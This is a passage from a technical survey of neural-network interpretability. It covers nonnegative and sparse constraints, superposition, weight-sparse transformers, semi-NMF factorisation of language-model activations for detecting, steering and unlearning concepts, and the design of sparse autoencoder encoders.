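Stronger weight decay gave higher mutual information gaps, generally higher than those of any β-VAE tested. The β-VAE, the standard comparison, encourages separate factors by multiplying the Gaussian penalty by a constant β. Adding a ReLU to the β-VAE also improved its scores, which is more direct evidence for nonnegativity because the rest of the method stayed the same. On dSprites, a similar dataset with five factors, the β-VAEs with the highest scores reconstructed the images badly because they had stopped using some of their units. A specialisation score is therefore hard to interpret without the reconstruction error.

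Shapes3D and dSprites contain every combination of their factors, so by the range condition they are the most favourable kind of data for specialised units.

### Cutting corners from the data

Dorrell and colleagues tested less favourable data by removing some combinations of factors. In their what-where task, a 9-by-9 image has one bright pixel. The network, which has one hidden layer of 25 units, reports which of nine regions contains the pixel and where in the region it is, each as a number from 1 to 9. These two numbers are the factors, so there are 81 possible combinations.

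With ReLU units and penalties on activity and weights, each unit learned to respond to one of the two answers. Without the constraints, the network still solved the task, but its units were mixed. The results were the same for images of letter-like shapes as for single pixels.

Dorrell and colleagues then changed the training data by removing one corner of the 9-by-9 grid of answer combinations, removing combinations along the grid's diagonal, or repeating some diagonal combinations to correlate the two answers. All three changes make the answers statistically dependent. At equal levels of dependence, removing the corner caused much more mixing in the units than correlating the answers did, and removing the diagonal caused none.

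When the factors are dependent, the mutual information ratio is misleading, because a unit that responds only to "what" also carries some information about "where". These experiments therefore use *conditional InfoM*, which counts only the information a unit adds about each factor once all the others are known. As before, it compares the largest of these values with their sum.

Removing a single corner combination didn't mix the units, but removing more did. The linear condition predicts that more combinations can be missing before the units mix. For a 9-by-9 grid with a triangular cut, it predicts that the units stay specialised with six combinations missing and mix with ten. Some difference is expected, because the trained networks could use nonlinear codes and accept small errors. For networks like these, the theory is better at predicting which data cause mixing than exactly how much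 data can be removed before mixing starts.

The pattern held in deeper networks. A nonlinear autoencoder compressed three factors into six units, and removing a corner of the data made those units mix the factors far more than removing the centre or correlating the factors did. Recurrent ReLU networks trained to imitate randomly generated networks also stayed specialised as long as the extreme combinations remained in the data.

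The image experiment used *quantised latent autoencoding*, rather than a nonnegative network, on 12,288 images in which six factors varied. This method combines strong weight decay with units that can each take only ten values. Dorrell and colleagues regard the ten allowed values as a counterpart to nonnegativity and low energy, since they also make individual units matter and limit how much information each can hold. Removing combinations of extreme factor values from the data again did the most damage. This suggests that missing combinations also cause problems for other methods of separating factors, but it doesn't show how a nonnegative network would do on the same images.

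### Can a sparsity penalty replace nonnegativity?

ReLU units often output zero, so their effect might come from sparsity rather than nonnegativity. Whittington and colleagues attributed it to nonnegativity, because sparsity penalties had not produced specialised units in their linear networks.

That conclusion holds for the factors they used, which were uniform and therefore never sparse. If two independent factors, a and b, are instead each 0 in 90 per cent of cases and −1 or 1 in 5 per cent each, the average absolute values of two specialised units add up to 0.20, while those of (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 add up to 0.27. A sparsity penalty on signed units therefore favours specialised units when the factors are usually absent, just as sparse coding recovers planted sparse causes. This fits Whittington and colleagues' simulations with categories, where a sparsity penalty worked.

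A sparsity penalty also acts differently on nonnegative units, because their average absolute activation is just their average activation. Factors that are uniform between −1 and 1 average zero, so this equals the baseline, and the penalty is 2 for the specialised pair and 2.8 for the pair 0.8a − 0.6b and 0.6a + 0.8b. On signed units, the same penalty favours mixtures of these factors. Combining sparsity with nonnegativity is therefore less risky than using sparsity alone when the distribution of the factors is unknown.

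Penalising the absolute weights didn't produce specialised units either, probably because every input in the task mixed all six factors. A unit needs a weight from each input to isolate one factor, but only a single weight to copy one mixed input. Sparse weights could help only if the inputs were already closer to the factors.

### Earlier nonnegative networks

The first nonnegative autoencoders mostly constrained the weights, following NMF. Lemme, Reinhart and Steil (2012) used the same weights for the encoder and decoder, and made negative weights decay faster than positive ones. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues also penalised negative weights, and their autoencoder learned parts of the ORL faces.

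A decoder with nonnegative weights can only add light to an image, which makes its features parts. Most hidden layers also have to subtract. For example, a network that decides whether the top of an image is brighter than the bottom has to subtract one from the other, which requires negative weights somewhere. The recipe above constrains only the activations, not the weights, so it is closer to semi-NMF. It can produce a unit that represents an object's colour or size, but there is no reason for that unit's feature to look like a part.

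Wang, Zhang and colleagues brought nonnegativity to contrastive learning in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024). Contrastive learning trains a network without labels by giving similar codes to two altered copies of the same image, such as two crops, and dissimilar codes to unrelated images. One standard version of the loss amounts to the approximation

A ≈ ZᵀZ,

where A records how often two views come from the same image, suitably normalised, and each column of Z is the code of one view. Rotating all the codes leaves ZᵀZ unchanged, so the loss can't settle what any single unit responds to. Wang, Zhang and colleagues put a ReLU on the output. The problem then becomes a symmetric form of NMF, and their units responded more consistently to images of the same class than those of the unconstrained version.

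Zhou and Klindt later found that nonnegative outputs don't always have this effect in networks trained to classify. A ReLU output gave specialised units when the factors were nonnegative and sparse, but mixed units when the factors lay on the surface of a sphere, an assumption common in the theory of contrastive learning.

### Why ordinary ReLU networks still contain mixed units

Ordinary networks have some specialised units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers who inspected recurrent language networks by hand around 2015 found units that tracked quotes, brackets and line length. But many units in trained networks respond to several unrelated things, even when every unit is a ReLU.

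Several of the reasons follow from the experiments above. Standard training includes weight decay but usually no penalty on activity, and a layer may have to compute something nonlinear before its factors can separate. Real data also lack many extreme combinations of factor values. Even a low-energy ReLU layer can avoid baselines by using pairs of opposed units, and these pairs may mix factors or specialise in single ones at the same energy.

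The theorems that require exact reconstruction also assume at least as many units as factors, but a network trained on text or photographs could use far more features than any of its layers has units. In *superposition*, a layer stores these features as overlapping directions in its activity. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition as the idea that an ordinary network approximates the computations of a much larger, untangled sparse network.

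Three features in two units are enough to show how it works. Give the features directions of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees, so that any two overlap by −0.5. If only the first feature is present, with an amount of 1, the overlaps of the layer's activity with the three directions are

1, −0.5 and −0.5.

A ReLU on the output sets the last two to zero and recovers the amounts exactly. If the first two features are both present, the overlaps are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the ReLU recovers only half of each amount. So the scheme is lossless when the features occur one at a time, and its errors grow as they occur together.

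In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to reconstruct artificial features through a layer with fewer units than features, followed by a ReLU at the output. When the features were usually present, the networks kept only as many as the layer had units and dropped the rest. When the features were rare, the networks learned to store more of them as overlapping directions.

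At most two of the three features in the example could have a unit to themselves, so every rotation of the layer leaves some mixing. Sparse data therefore help an algorithm identify the true features, but also let a narrow layer mix them with less error. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to use the first effect to undo the second.

### How wide the layer has to be

Zhou and Klindt worked out when width matters for a network trained to classify. In their model, a fixed, invertible nonlinear function turns n factors into an input. The log of the ratio of any two labels' probabilities is linear in the factors. The *effective dimension* is the number of independent combinations of the factors that the labels depend on, which may be less than n.

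If the layer has at least that many units, the network can match the label probabilities exactly. The network's log-ratios are linear in its activations, and the true log-ratios are linear in the factors. When the two match, the activations must also be linear in the factors, apart from any part that the classifier ignores. The best network therefore undoes the nonlinear function up to a linear mixture, even though the loss has no term for the factors.

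A layer with fewer units than the labels' effective dimension can't match the true label probabilities with a linear code, because some change in the factors would alter those probabilities while leaving every activation the same. Zhou and Klindt prove that making the code nonlinear then generally lowers the loss. They tested layers of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units on labels with an effective dimension of 8. Below 8 units, a nonlinear encoder fitted the labels better than a linear one for all three distributions of factors they tried. With 8 or 10 units, both encoders fitted the labels almost perfectly.

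For the theorem to guarantee specialised units rather than a linear mixture, the network must have exactly as many units as there are factors, and the labels must depend on every factor. The factors and activations must be nonnegative. Within each class, the factors must be independent and exponentially distributed, so small values are common and large ones rare. The network must also have the lowest activity energy among the best classifiers with the same total within-class variance.

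Every factor here has a minimum of zero, so no unit needs an added baseline, but mixing factors in one unit still raises its average activation. Suppose two factors, a and b, each have a mean and variance of 1 within a class. A unit that responds to only one of them has an energy of 1 + 1² = 2. The unit 0.8a + 0.6b has the same variance but a mean of 1.4, so its energy is 1 + 1.4² = 2.96.

The experiments used five factors, five units and 100 classes. Zhou and Klindt paired each unit with one factor and averaged the correlations, so a score of 1 means perfect specialisation. Without weight decay, only three of ten runs had reached a score of 0.90 after a million updates. With a weight decay of 0.03, all ten did, typically within about 130,000 updates. The table shows how the average score changed when they varied one condition at a time.

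| Change from the reference setting | Score |
|---|---|
| None (ReLU output, weight decay 0.03) | 0.994 |
| No weight decay | 0.829 |
| Output that lets weakened negative values through | 0.987 |
| Linear output | 0.968 |
| Factors with a correlation of 0.5 within classes | 0.968 |
| Log-normal instead of exponential factors | 0.668 |
| Signs of factors flipped 10 per cent of the time | 0.770 |
| Signs of factors flipped half the time | 0.049 |

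It is surprising that the units specialise even with a linear output. Without nonnegativity, rotating the five units and the classifier's weights to match changes neither the predictions nor the sum of the squared weights, so the objective doesn't favour specialised units. The preference must come from the training procedure. A plausible source is the optimiser, AdamW, which scales each weight's step separately, so rotated versions of the same network can train differently. If so, part of the specialisation in other experiments may also come from the optimiser rather than the constraints, and an ablation that removes only the ReLU can't separate the two effects.

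In these tests, nonnegative factors mattered more than nonnegative units. This is awkward to apply in practice, because users can choose the units but not the factors, which the data determine.

When there are more factors than units, some factors can't have their own specialised unit, but a sparse dictionary may still recover the factors. Zhou and Klindt prove this under three conditions. The layer must be at least as wide as the effective dimension, each input must contain at most k active factors, and the labels must depend on the factors in a way that lets the classifier distinguish any two different sets of factor amounts with at most k active factors. The part of the layer's activity that the classifier uses then determines how much of each factor is present.

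They tested this with 16 factors, 8 units and one to three active factors per input. A sparse-coding algorithm that was given the features recovered the factors almost perfectly, whereas linear regression explained only about half of their variance. When the algorithm also had to learn the features, as it would with a real network, its score was about 0.86 with one active factor and fell noticeably with two or three. The encoder was linear in the factors from the start, so recovery is hard even when the network behaves exactly as the theory predicts.

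Nobody knows the true factors for real networks, so Zhou and Klindt tested the theory indirectly. If specialised units reflect the data rather than accidents of one training run, other networks should have similar units. They scored each unit's interpretability automatically and found the unit in another network most correlated with it. In all twelve comparisons among four image networks, more interpretable units tended to have closer matches. The relation was weaker in three language models. In two macaques it was also positive, but too weak to distinguish from chance (r = 0.16 and 0.14). Units could also match because the networks have similar architectures or training images, so the results agree with the theory but don't test its conditions.

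### Making the weights sparse

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI mainly constrained the connections between units rather than the units' activity. If each unit connects to only a few others, spreading one concept over many units becomes difficult. They trained *transformers*, the kind of network behind current language models, on Python code. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero. They constrained activations more mildly, leaving about 1 in 4 nonzero.

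After each training step, the method keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the others to zero. It starts by keeping all the weights, then gradually reduces the number it keeps to the target. This fixes the number of nonzero weights directly, whereas a penalty only encourages weights to be small.

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a program, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task they searched for the smallest *circuit*, a set of units and connections that performs the task when every other unit is frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. Freezing only the circuit's units severely damaged performance.

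The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. An early layer produces one signal that is positive at any opening quote and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later *attention head*, a component that copies information between positions in the text, uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing quote.

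The channel for quote type is specialised, but it takes both positive and negative values. It can therefore represent two alternatives, for which a nonnegative code without a baseline would need two units. Sparse connections can evidently produce interpretable units even when negative values are allowed. They probably work better here than in Whittington and colleagues' linear network because the input is a sequence of separate symbols rather than a dense mixture of factors.

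Another circuit let Gao and colleagues predict one of the model's mistakes. To detect whether a list is nested inside another, the model averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. A long list should dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. Tests confirmed this, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher roughly a day. In the string circuit, only some units kept the same meaning across the whole training set, so finding a small circuit for one task doesn't guarantee that its units are specialised everywhere else.

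Sparser weights also make a model of a given size less capable. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe the sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Training is inefficient partly because the method still computes a gradient for every weight, including the many it then resets to zero.

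Barez and colleagues class weight-sparse training as interpretability by design, along with methods that make features or attention sparse. All of these require training a new model. For models that already exist, Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model alongside the ordinary one, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two at every layer. In results they call preliminary, the sparse model learns to match the ordinary one's computations closely enough that either model can finish a computation the other began.

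## Factorising the activations of a network already trained

Researchers can apply these constraints to a trained network without retraining it, by recording and factorising its activations. Each column of X holds one layer's activations for one input, such as a crop of a photograph or a word in a sentence. A feature is a pattern of activity across the layer's units, and the code lists how much of each pattern the input produces. Features don't have to correspond to individual units, so they can separate factors that every unit mixes.

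Plain NMF suits activations taken after a ReLU, which are never negative. Many layers in newer networks also have negative activations, which a nonnegative reconstruction can at best replace with zero. Preprocessing can remove the negative values, but Barez and colleagues warn that this may distort the structure of the activations. They note that most work on network activations uses semi-NMF instead. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) uses NMF for ResNets (image networks with ReLU units) and semi-NMF for vision transformers.

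### Nonnegative codes with signed features

Lee and Seung's multiplicative update doesn't work for semi-NMF, because the dot product of a signed feature and an input can be negative. Suppose the features are (2, −1) and (−1, 2), the activations are (3, −1), and the code starts at (1, 1). The features' dot products with the activations are 7 and −5, and their dot products with the reconstruction are 1 and 1. The update would multiply the second entry of the code by −5, making it negative.

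Ding, Li and Jordan's rule from 2010 avoids this by separating positive from negative terms:

$$z_k\leftarrow z_k\sqrt{\frac{[D^\top x]^+_k+([D^\top D]^-z)_k}{[D^\top x]^-_k+([D^\top D]^+z)_k}}.$$

A plus sign keeps only the positive entries, and a minus sign keeps the absolute values of the negative ones, so every term is nonnegative. In the example, the two factors are √(11/5) = 1.48 and √(4/10) = 0.63, and one update lowers the squared error from 8 to 1.05. Further updates approach the exact code, (1.67, 0.33). When the derivative of the error is zero, the ratio equals 1 and the code stops changing.

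The features are easier to update because nothing constrains them. With the codes fixed, the best features are the ordinary least-squares solution, D = XZᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹.

The features are harder to identify when they no longer have to be nonnegative. Choosing among the exact solutions requires a further criterion, such as minimum volume or sparse features.

### From image crops to named features

Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk's *Deep Feature Factorization* (2018) was an early use of NMF on the activations of image networks. CRAFT (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) made NMF part of a procedure for explaining a classifier. As *Sparks of Explainability* describes it, CRAFT takes random crops from images of one class, such as parachutes, and runs each crop through the network. It averages each crop's activations over positions to get one column of X, then applies NMF to X. To describe a new image,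 it keeps D fixed and solves for the best nonnegative code.

Cropping helps because a whole photograph contains many things, whereas a small crop may contain only a wheel or a patch of sky. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* cuts each of 100 images into 16 evenly spaced patches of 64 by 64 pixels, then enlarges them to the network's input size. Its networks had been trained on randomly cropped and resized images, so the enlarged patches were similar to their training inputs.

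A feature is a list of numbers, so the analyst needs example images to see what it might represent. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) searches 50,000 images for the positions where the network's activations are closest in direction to the feature, and shows the eight best matches as crops 32 or 74 pixels wide, depending on the layer.

Looking at crops doesn't reveal whether the network uses a feature. According to *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (Roberts, 2025), NMF-based methods measure this by varying the codes and calculating each feature's *total Sobol index*, the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when the amounts of all the other features are fixed. Suppose a class score is 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise, and each feature is present half the time, independently of the other. Each feature alone accounts for a third of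 the variance, and their interaction accounts for the last third, so each feature's total index is 2/3. Total indices can add up to more than 1 because they count each interaction once for every feature involved.

These indices describe how the network responds to the reconstruction DZ. If the factorisation loses information that the classifier uses, the indices don't attribute that information to any feature. *FACE* (2025) addresses this by changing the NMF objective so that the features must also preserve the classifier's predictions.

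### Coherent features, poor reconstructions

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent comparison for vision. It compares its own method, which splits each unit into several subunits, with semi-NMF, PCA and eight neural-network methods, including seven kinds of sparse autoencoder. The main test used a 768-unit layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer, with 6,144 semi-NMF features.

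Three vision-language models compared pairs of features. For each pair, they received the nine images that activated each feature most strongly and chose the more coherent set. Semi-NMF won 78 per cent of its comparisons, more than any other method. DUNE won 67 per cent and the original units 43 per cent. On a second vision transformer, however, semi-NMF won only 47 per cent and came eighth of twelve.

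On another measure, semi-NMF did worse than the original units even on DINOv2. Bağcı and colleagues used a separate network to calculate how similar the 30 images that most strongly activated each feature were to one another. Semi-NMF scored 55.9 and the original units scored 59.9. No people rated the features in either test, so it isn't clear which measure is closer to human judgement.

Semi-NMF also reproduced the activations badly, explaining 57 per cent of their variance, compared with 85 to 90 per cent for the better sparse autoencoders. Replacing the activations with the reconstructions lowered the network's classification accuracy from 84.3 to 78.3 per cent. The way the features were fitted is a more likely cause than the use of nonnegative codes. With nonnegative codes, a dictionary that held every axis and its negative would need only 1,536 features to reproduce any activation exactly,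 and this one had four times as many.

Repeated runs from different starting points gave fairly similar features. After pairing the features one to one across runs, Bağcı and colleagues measured an average similarity of 77 per cent. The most stable kind of sparse autoencoder reached 87 per cent and the least stable 13 per cent.

### Groups of units in language models

In 2021, Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun factorised the activations of the language model BERT into signed features and nonnegative codes. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applied semi-NMF to a different part of the network and tested whether the features could change what a model writes.

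Shafran and colleagues studied the *MLP layers* of transformers. An MLP layer computes the activations a of several thousand units from its input, then multiplies them by a weight matrix V and adds the result, Va, to the *residual stream*, the running total that passes information from one layer to the next. Each unit contributes its column of V multiplied by its activation. Shafran and colleagues hypothesise that groups of units act together to represent a concept, and that a model combines these groups by addition.

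Their data matrix has one column for each *token*, a word or piece of a word. They picked 20 concepts at random from a public catalogue of language-model features and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each. They then learned 100, 200, 300 or 400 features for each layer from these 200 sentences. The codes start as random numbers between 0 and 1 and the features as Gaussian noise. (The paper's main text swaps the two distributions, which would start some codes below zero, where the update rule doesn't work.) Each pass of the algorithm has four parts:

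1. Set the features to D = XZᵀ(ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹, where a small λ keeps the matrix inversion stable.
2. In each feature, keep the 1 per cent of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
3. Update the codes with Ding, Li and Jordan's rule.
4. Scale each feature's row of codes to length 1 and rescale the feature so that DZ stays the same.

The second step turns each feature into a small group of units. In Llama 3.1 8B, it keeps 1 per cent of the 14,336 units in a layer, or about 143. GPT-2 Small has only 3,072 units per layer, so Shafran and colleagues kept 5 per cent, or about 154. Like Hoyer's sparse features for faces, this step limits how much of the input one feature covers, not how many features an input uses. It can also raise the reconstruction error, so the algorithm as a whole has no guarantee against increases.

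Multiplying a feature d by V gives Vd, the vector that this group of units adds to the residual stream. A feature therefore has a known source in the network and a known effect on later layers. Its row of codes also shows which tokens it helps describe. In Llama, one feature was active on phrases about enacting, establishing or implementing something, and another on phrases about historical records.

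Shafran and colleagues call this decomposition parts-based, but its features can contain negative numbers. Two active features can cancel each other at the same unit, so they are not parts in the same sense as Lee and Seung's noses and mouths.

### Detecting a concept

The detection test measures whether a feature responds to new text that fits its label. GPT-4o-mini wrote the label after seeing the text that most strongly activated the feature. Each label was tested on five new sentences that expressed the concept and five neutral ones that didn't. Shafran and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the feature and the activations at each token, and kept the highest value in each sentence. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the average for the matching sentences to the average for the neutral ones, so a score above zero means that the feature responded more to its concept.

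In Llama and Gemma 2 2B, more than 75 per cent of the features scored above zero. With 100 features, the average score in Llama ranged from 2.99 in the first layer to 0.48 in the last. Using more features generally improved the scores, but lowered them in one layer of Gemma. The features usually did as well as or better than those of Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, two public collections of sparse autoencoders. Results for GPT-2 Small showed similar trends.

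This test uses the features but not the nonnegative codes. A feature's weight in a code depends on the other features, whereas its cosine is computed separately. Good scores are therefore evidence that the directions are meaningful, but not that the codes correctly describe which concepts a sentence contains.

### Steering the output

The second test was *steering*. Shafran and colleagues gave a model the words "I think that" and added a feature to its activations as it continued the text. Because some features suppress a concept, they tried both the feature and its negative, each at seven strengths. They generated eight continuations for each combination of sign and strength, or 112 per feature. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each continuation expressed the concept and how fluent it was, both from 0 to 2. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings for the best combination.

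The table shows the average scores in Llama when each feature kept 1 or 10 per cent of its units. The two tests used different layers.

| Detection: layer | 1% | 10% | Steering: layer | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.99 | 2.51 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 1.78 | 8 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 12 | 0.81 | 1.03 | 16 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 18 | 2.35 | 1.86 | 23 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 25 | 1.89 | 1.98 | 31 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
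| 31 | 0.48 | 0.51 | | | |

Shafran and colleagues describe 1 per cent as the best setting in both tests. That is true of steering, but for detection 10 per cent scored higher in four of the six layers. All these differences are small compared with the variation between features.

The steering scores are low in absolute terms. Perfectly fluent text with a concept rating of only 0.25 would score 0.44, about the average for the best layer. A typical feature therefore steered the text only weakly.

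The semi-NMF features still scored higher than sparse autoencoders in every layer tested in Llama and Gemma. The steering tests didn't include GPT-2 Small. The semi-NMF features also often matched or beat *difference-in-means*, a supervised method that averages the activations over 72 sentences about a concept and subtracts the average over 72 neutral ones. Shafran and colleagues plot these comparisons but give no table of scores for the other methods.

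### How fair was the comparison?

The sparse autoencoders were at some disadvantage. Shafran and colleagues trained one set of them, with 100 features each, on the same 200 sentences, which is far less text than autoencoders normally learn from. They trained 252 autoencoders to find good ones, but report that training was unstable, with features active too often at some settings and never active at others. The public autoencoders had learned from far more text, but the tests used 100 of their features chosen at random, while semi-NMF had learned all its features from sentences written to express clear concepts.

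The evaluation also relied heavily on GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the training sentences and the labels and rated the steering. Shafran and colleagues compared its ratings with human ones on 50 examples and found a rank correlation of 0.8, which supports the ratings but doesn't test the labels. One Llama feature responded to the word "resonate", in phrases such as "resonating with the". That may reflect GPT-4o-mini's writing style more than how Llama organises concepts.

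For the later layers, each feature's label came from the words it makes more or less likely when projected onto the model's vocabulary. The steering test then checks whether the feature makes the model write about those words. This is a reasonable check that a feature's direct effect persists in whole sentences, but a feature could pass it without responding to the same concept in the input.

The starting point made little difference to the average scores. In layer 23 of Llama, the steering score was 0.45 from random starts, 0.47 when k-means supplied the starting features and 0.41 when the singular value decomposition did. K-means starts needed about 1,500 iterations to converge, and random starts about 3,300. Shafran and colleagues didn't report whether the features matched across runs, so the runs may have found different features despite their similar average scores.

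The experiments also did not isolate the effect of nonnegativity, because every version had nonnegative codes and only the sparsity of the features varied. A version with signed codes and equally sparse features would show whether the sign constraint matters.

### Merging features into broader ones

The dictionary D is itself a matrix, so semi-NMF can factorise it again:

$$X\approx D_0Z_0,\qquad D_0\approx D_1Z_1.$$

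If D₁ has fewer features than D₀, each broad feature has to help describe several fine ones. Shafran and colleagues repeated the factorisation with 400, 200, 100 and 50 features, then adjusted all the levels together by gradient descent. They drew a tree by linking each broad feature to the fine features that use it most.

They tried this on GPT-2 Small with 200 sentences about days, months and other units of time. Features for single weekdays merged into features for the middle and end of the week, and then into one for days of the week in general. The features for the seven days also shared many of their strongest units, and those for Saturday and Sunday shared more with each other than with the other five.

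Shafran and colleagues then tested these groups in GPT-2 Large by amplifying some of the units and measuring the *logits*, the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. Amplifying the units shared by all seven days raised every day's logit by 4.7 to 6.0. A rise of 5.8, for example, multiplies a word's probability relative to that of an unaffected word by about 330.

Amplifying the units that belonged to only one day raised that day's logit, by 0.5 for Tuesday and up to 4.5 for Thursday. It lowered the logits of other days in 40 of 42 cases. The model therefore seems to combine a shared group of units for "weekday" with smaller groups that select one day and suppress the rest.

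The weekdays were a favourable example because they form a small, closed set of similar words. A broader test used 873 sentences about objects and their parts or members. For each broad feature, Shafran and colleagues measured what share of the words promoted by its fine features were also among the 50 words the broad feature promoted most. The share averaged 46 per cent in Llama and 37 per cent in Gemma, compared with 5 and 0 per cent for randomly chosen features.

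They conclude that the hierarchy belongs to the model and is not an artefact of the factorisation. The random comparison doesn't fully support this. The second factorisation builds each fine feature as a sum of broad ones, which alone would cause some overlap between the words a fine feature promotes and those promoted by the broad feature above it. A stricter control would apply the same factorisation to features with no real hierarchy. The weekday intervention is better evidence, because it acts on the units themselves and the shared and separate units had clearly different effects.

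### Later uses and larger dictionaries

The same laboratory has since used semi-NMF features to remove knowledge from models. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) found features related to a topic, such as Harry Potter, and removed their directions from the MLP weights. They tested the method on 18 topics, using multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25 per cent. The table compares this method with CRISP, which trains a model to suppress features from a sparse autoencoder.

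| Model and method | Erased topic | Similar topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unchanged | 73.3% | 89.2% |
| Gemma, semi-NMF | 43.7% | 69.9% |
| Gemma, CRISP | 32.9% | 70.9% |
| Llama, unchanged | 84.4% | 92.4% |
| Llama, semi-NMF | 43.8% | 75.1% |
| Llama, CRISP | 36.9% | 76.6% |

Removing the semi-NMF features clearly affected the target knowledge but also damaged knowledge of neighbouring topics. CRISP removed more of the target knowledge and did slightly less damage, so semi-NMF's advantage in steering didn't carry over to this task.

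Suslik and colleagues also edited the *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. For these they used a factorisation with no sign constraint, in which each feature could apply to only 1 per cent of the tokens. Adding this edit lowered accuracy on the erased topic to 37.7 per cent in Gemma and 29.1 per cent in Llama, and accuracy on similar topics rose. Retraining on a few paragraphs about the topic then restored only 6 percentage points of accuracy. Sparsity without nonnegativity was evidently enough to find useful features of embeddings, though this may not hold for MLP activations.

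Larger dictionaries for language models remain mostly untested. Shafran and colleagues' benchmarks stopped at 400 features, and they write that going further would need more engineering. Scaling up is difficult partly because the algorithm stores a code for every token and updates all the codes on each pass. With 32,000 features and 100 million tokens, Z would have 3.2 trillion entries. Shafran and colleagues suggest projected gradient descent as a possible replacement for the multiplicative updates.

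Members of the group used another method when they did work at that scale. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activations of Llama and Gemma into as many as 32,000 regions, each with its own centre and ten directions of variation. They argue that some concepts occupy a region or a curved surface, which a list of single directions describes badly. In most settings, moving activations towards a region's centre steered the models better than using sparse-autoencoder features did.

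Bağcı and colleagues came closest to independently testing semi-NMF with thousands of features, but they used images and measured coherence rather than steering. In their survey, Barez and colleagues, who include Shafran and Geva, describe semi-NMF as competitive with sparse autoencoders in small evaluations but say that systematic large-scale comparisons are limited.

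## Sparse autoencoders and the choice of nonnegative or signed codes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder that computes the code of any input in one step, so it doesn't have to store a code for every token as semi-NMF does. This has let researchers learn dictionaries with millions of features from language models. In most SAEs, as in semi-NMF, the codes are nonnegative but the features can have entries of either sign. Sparse coding worked without nonnegative codes, and researchers disagree about whether SAEs need them.

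### One step of sparse coding

Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, derive the common encoders from sparse coding. For a fixed dictionary D, the best code z for an input x minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert x-b-Dz\rVert^2+\lambda R(z),$$

where R is a sparsity penalty and b is a constant vector that belongs to every reconstruction.

The *proximal gradient method* solves this problem by alternating two steps. The first is gradient descent on the squared error, which changes the code from z to u = z + Dᵀ(x − b − Dz) if the step size is 1. The second replaces u with prox(u), the code v that minimises ½‖v − u‖² + λR(v), and so balances staying close to u against lowering the penalty.

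From a start at z = 0, the first move gives u = Dᵀ(x − b), which is each feature's overlap with the input. An SAE stops after this single step. To recover some of the lost accuracy, it learns separate weights W and biases c for the encoder instead of reusing Dᵀ and −Dᵀb:

$$z=\mathrm{prox}(W^\top x+c),\qquad \hat x=Dz+b.$$

The entries of Wᵀx + c are the *pre-activations*, and the penalty determines what prox does to them. If R is the sum of absolute values and codes must be nonnegative, each entry u becomes max(u − λ, 0), a shifted ReLU. If R counts the nonzero entries, keeping an entry adds λ to the objective and dropping it adds u²/2, so prox is the *JumpReLU*, which leaves entries of at least √(2λ) unchanged and sets the rest to zero. *TopK* replaces the penalty with a limit of k nonzero entries and keeps the k largest. AbsTopK, the encoder Zhu and colleagues propose, keeps the k entries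 with the largest absolute values, including negative ones.

The table shows all four applied to the pre-activations (0.9, −0.7, 0.2). The last column gives the squared error if the features are perpendicular, have length 1 and are present in these amounts.

| Encoder | Sign constraint | Code | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a shift of 0.3 | Nonnegative | (0.6, 0, 0) | 0.62 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 | Nonnegative | (0.9, 0, 0) | 0.53 |
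| TopK, k = 2 | Nonnegative | (0.9, 0, 0.2) | 0.49 |
| AbsTopK, k = 2 | None | (0.9, −0.7, 0) | 0.04 |

The first three encoders discard the −0.7, although it has the second-largest magnitude. Sparsity doesn't require this. Without the nonnegativity constraint, the absolute-value penalty would give (0.6, −0.4, 0), which is also sparse.

### What one step misses

Overlapping features compete in sparse coding, and an encoder that computes the code in a single step leaves little room for this competition. With the earlier dictionary of two single pixels and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), and a very small penalty, the best code for the input (2, 1) is (1, 0, 1.41). The input's overlaps with the three features are (2, 1, 2.12). Using these as the code would give the reconstruction (3.5, 2.5), much brighter than the input.

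Learned weights can fix part of this. For inputs without negative pixels, the best amount of the first feature is max(x₁ − x₂, 0), which a ReLU unit can compute, and the second feature works the same way. But the best amount of the diagonal is 1.41 times the smaller pixel, which no single ReLU unit can compute. The unit would have to output 0 for (2, 0) and (0, 2) but 1.41 for (1, 1). Since (1, 1) is the average of the other two inputs, its pre-activation is the average of theirs, so a unit with a positive output for (1, 1) must also have one for at least one of the other two.

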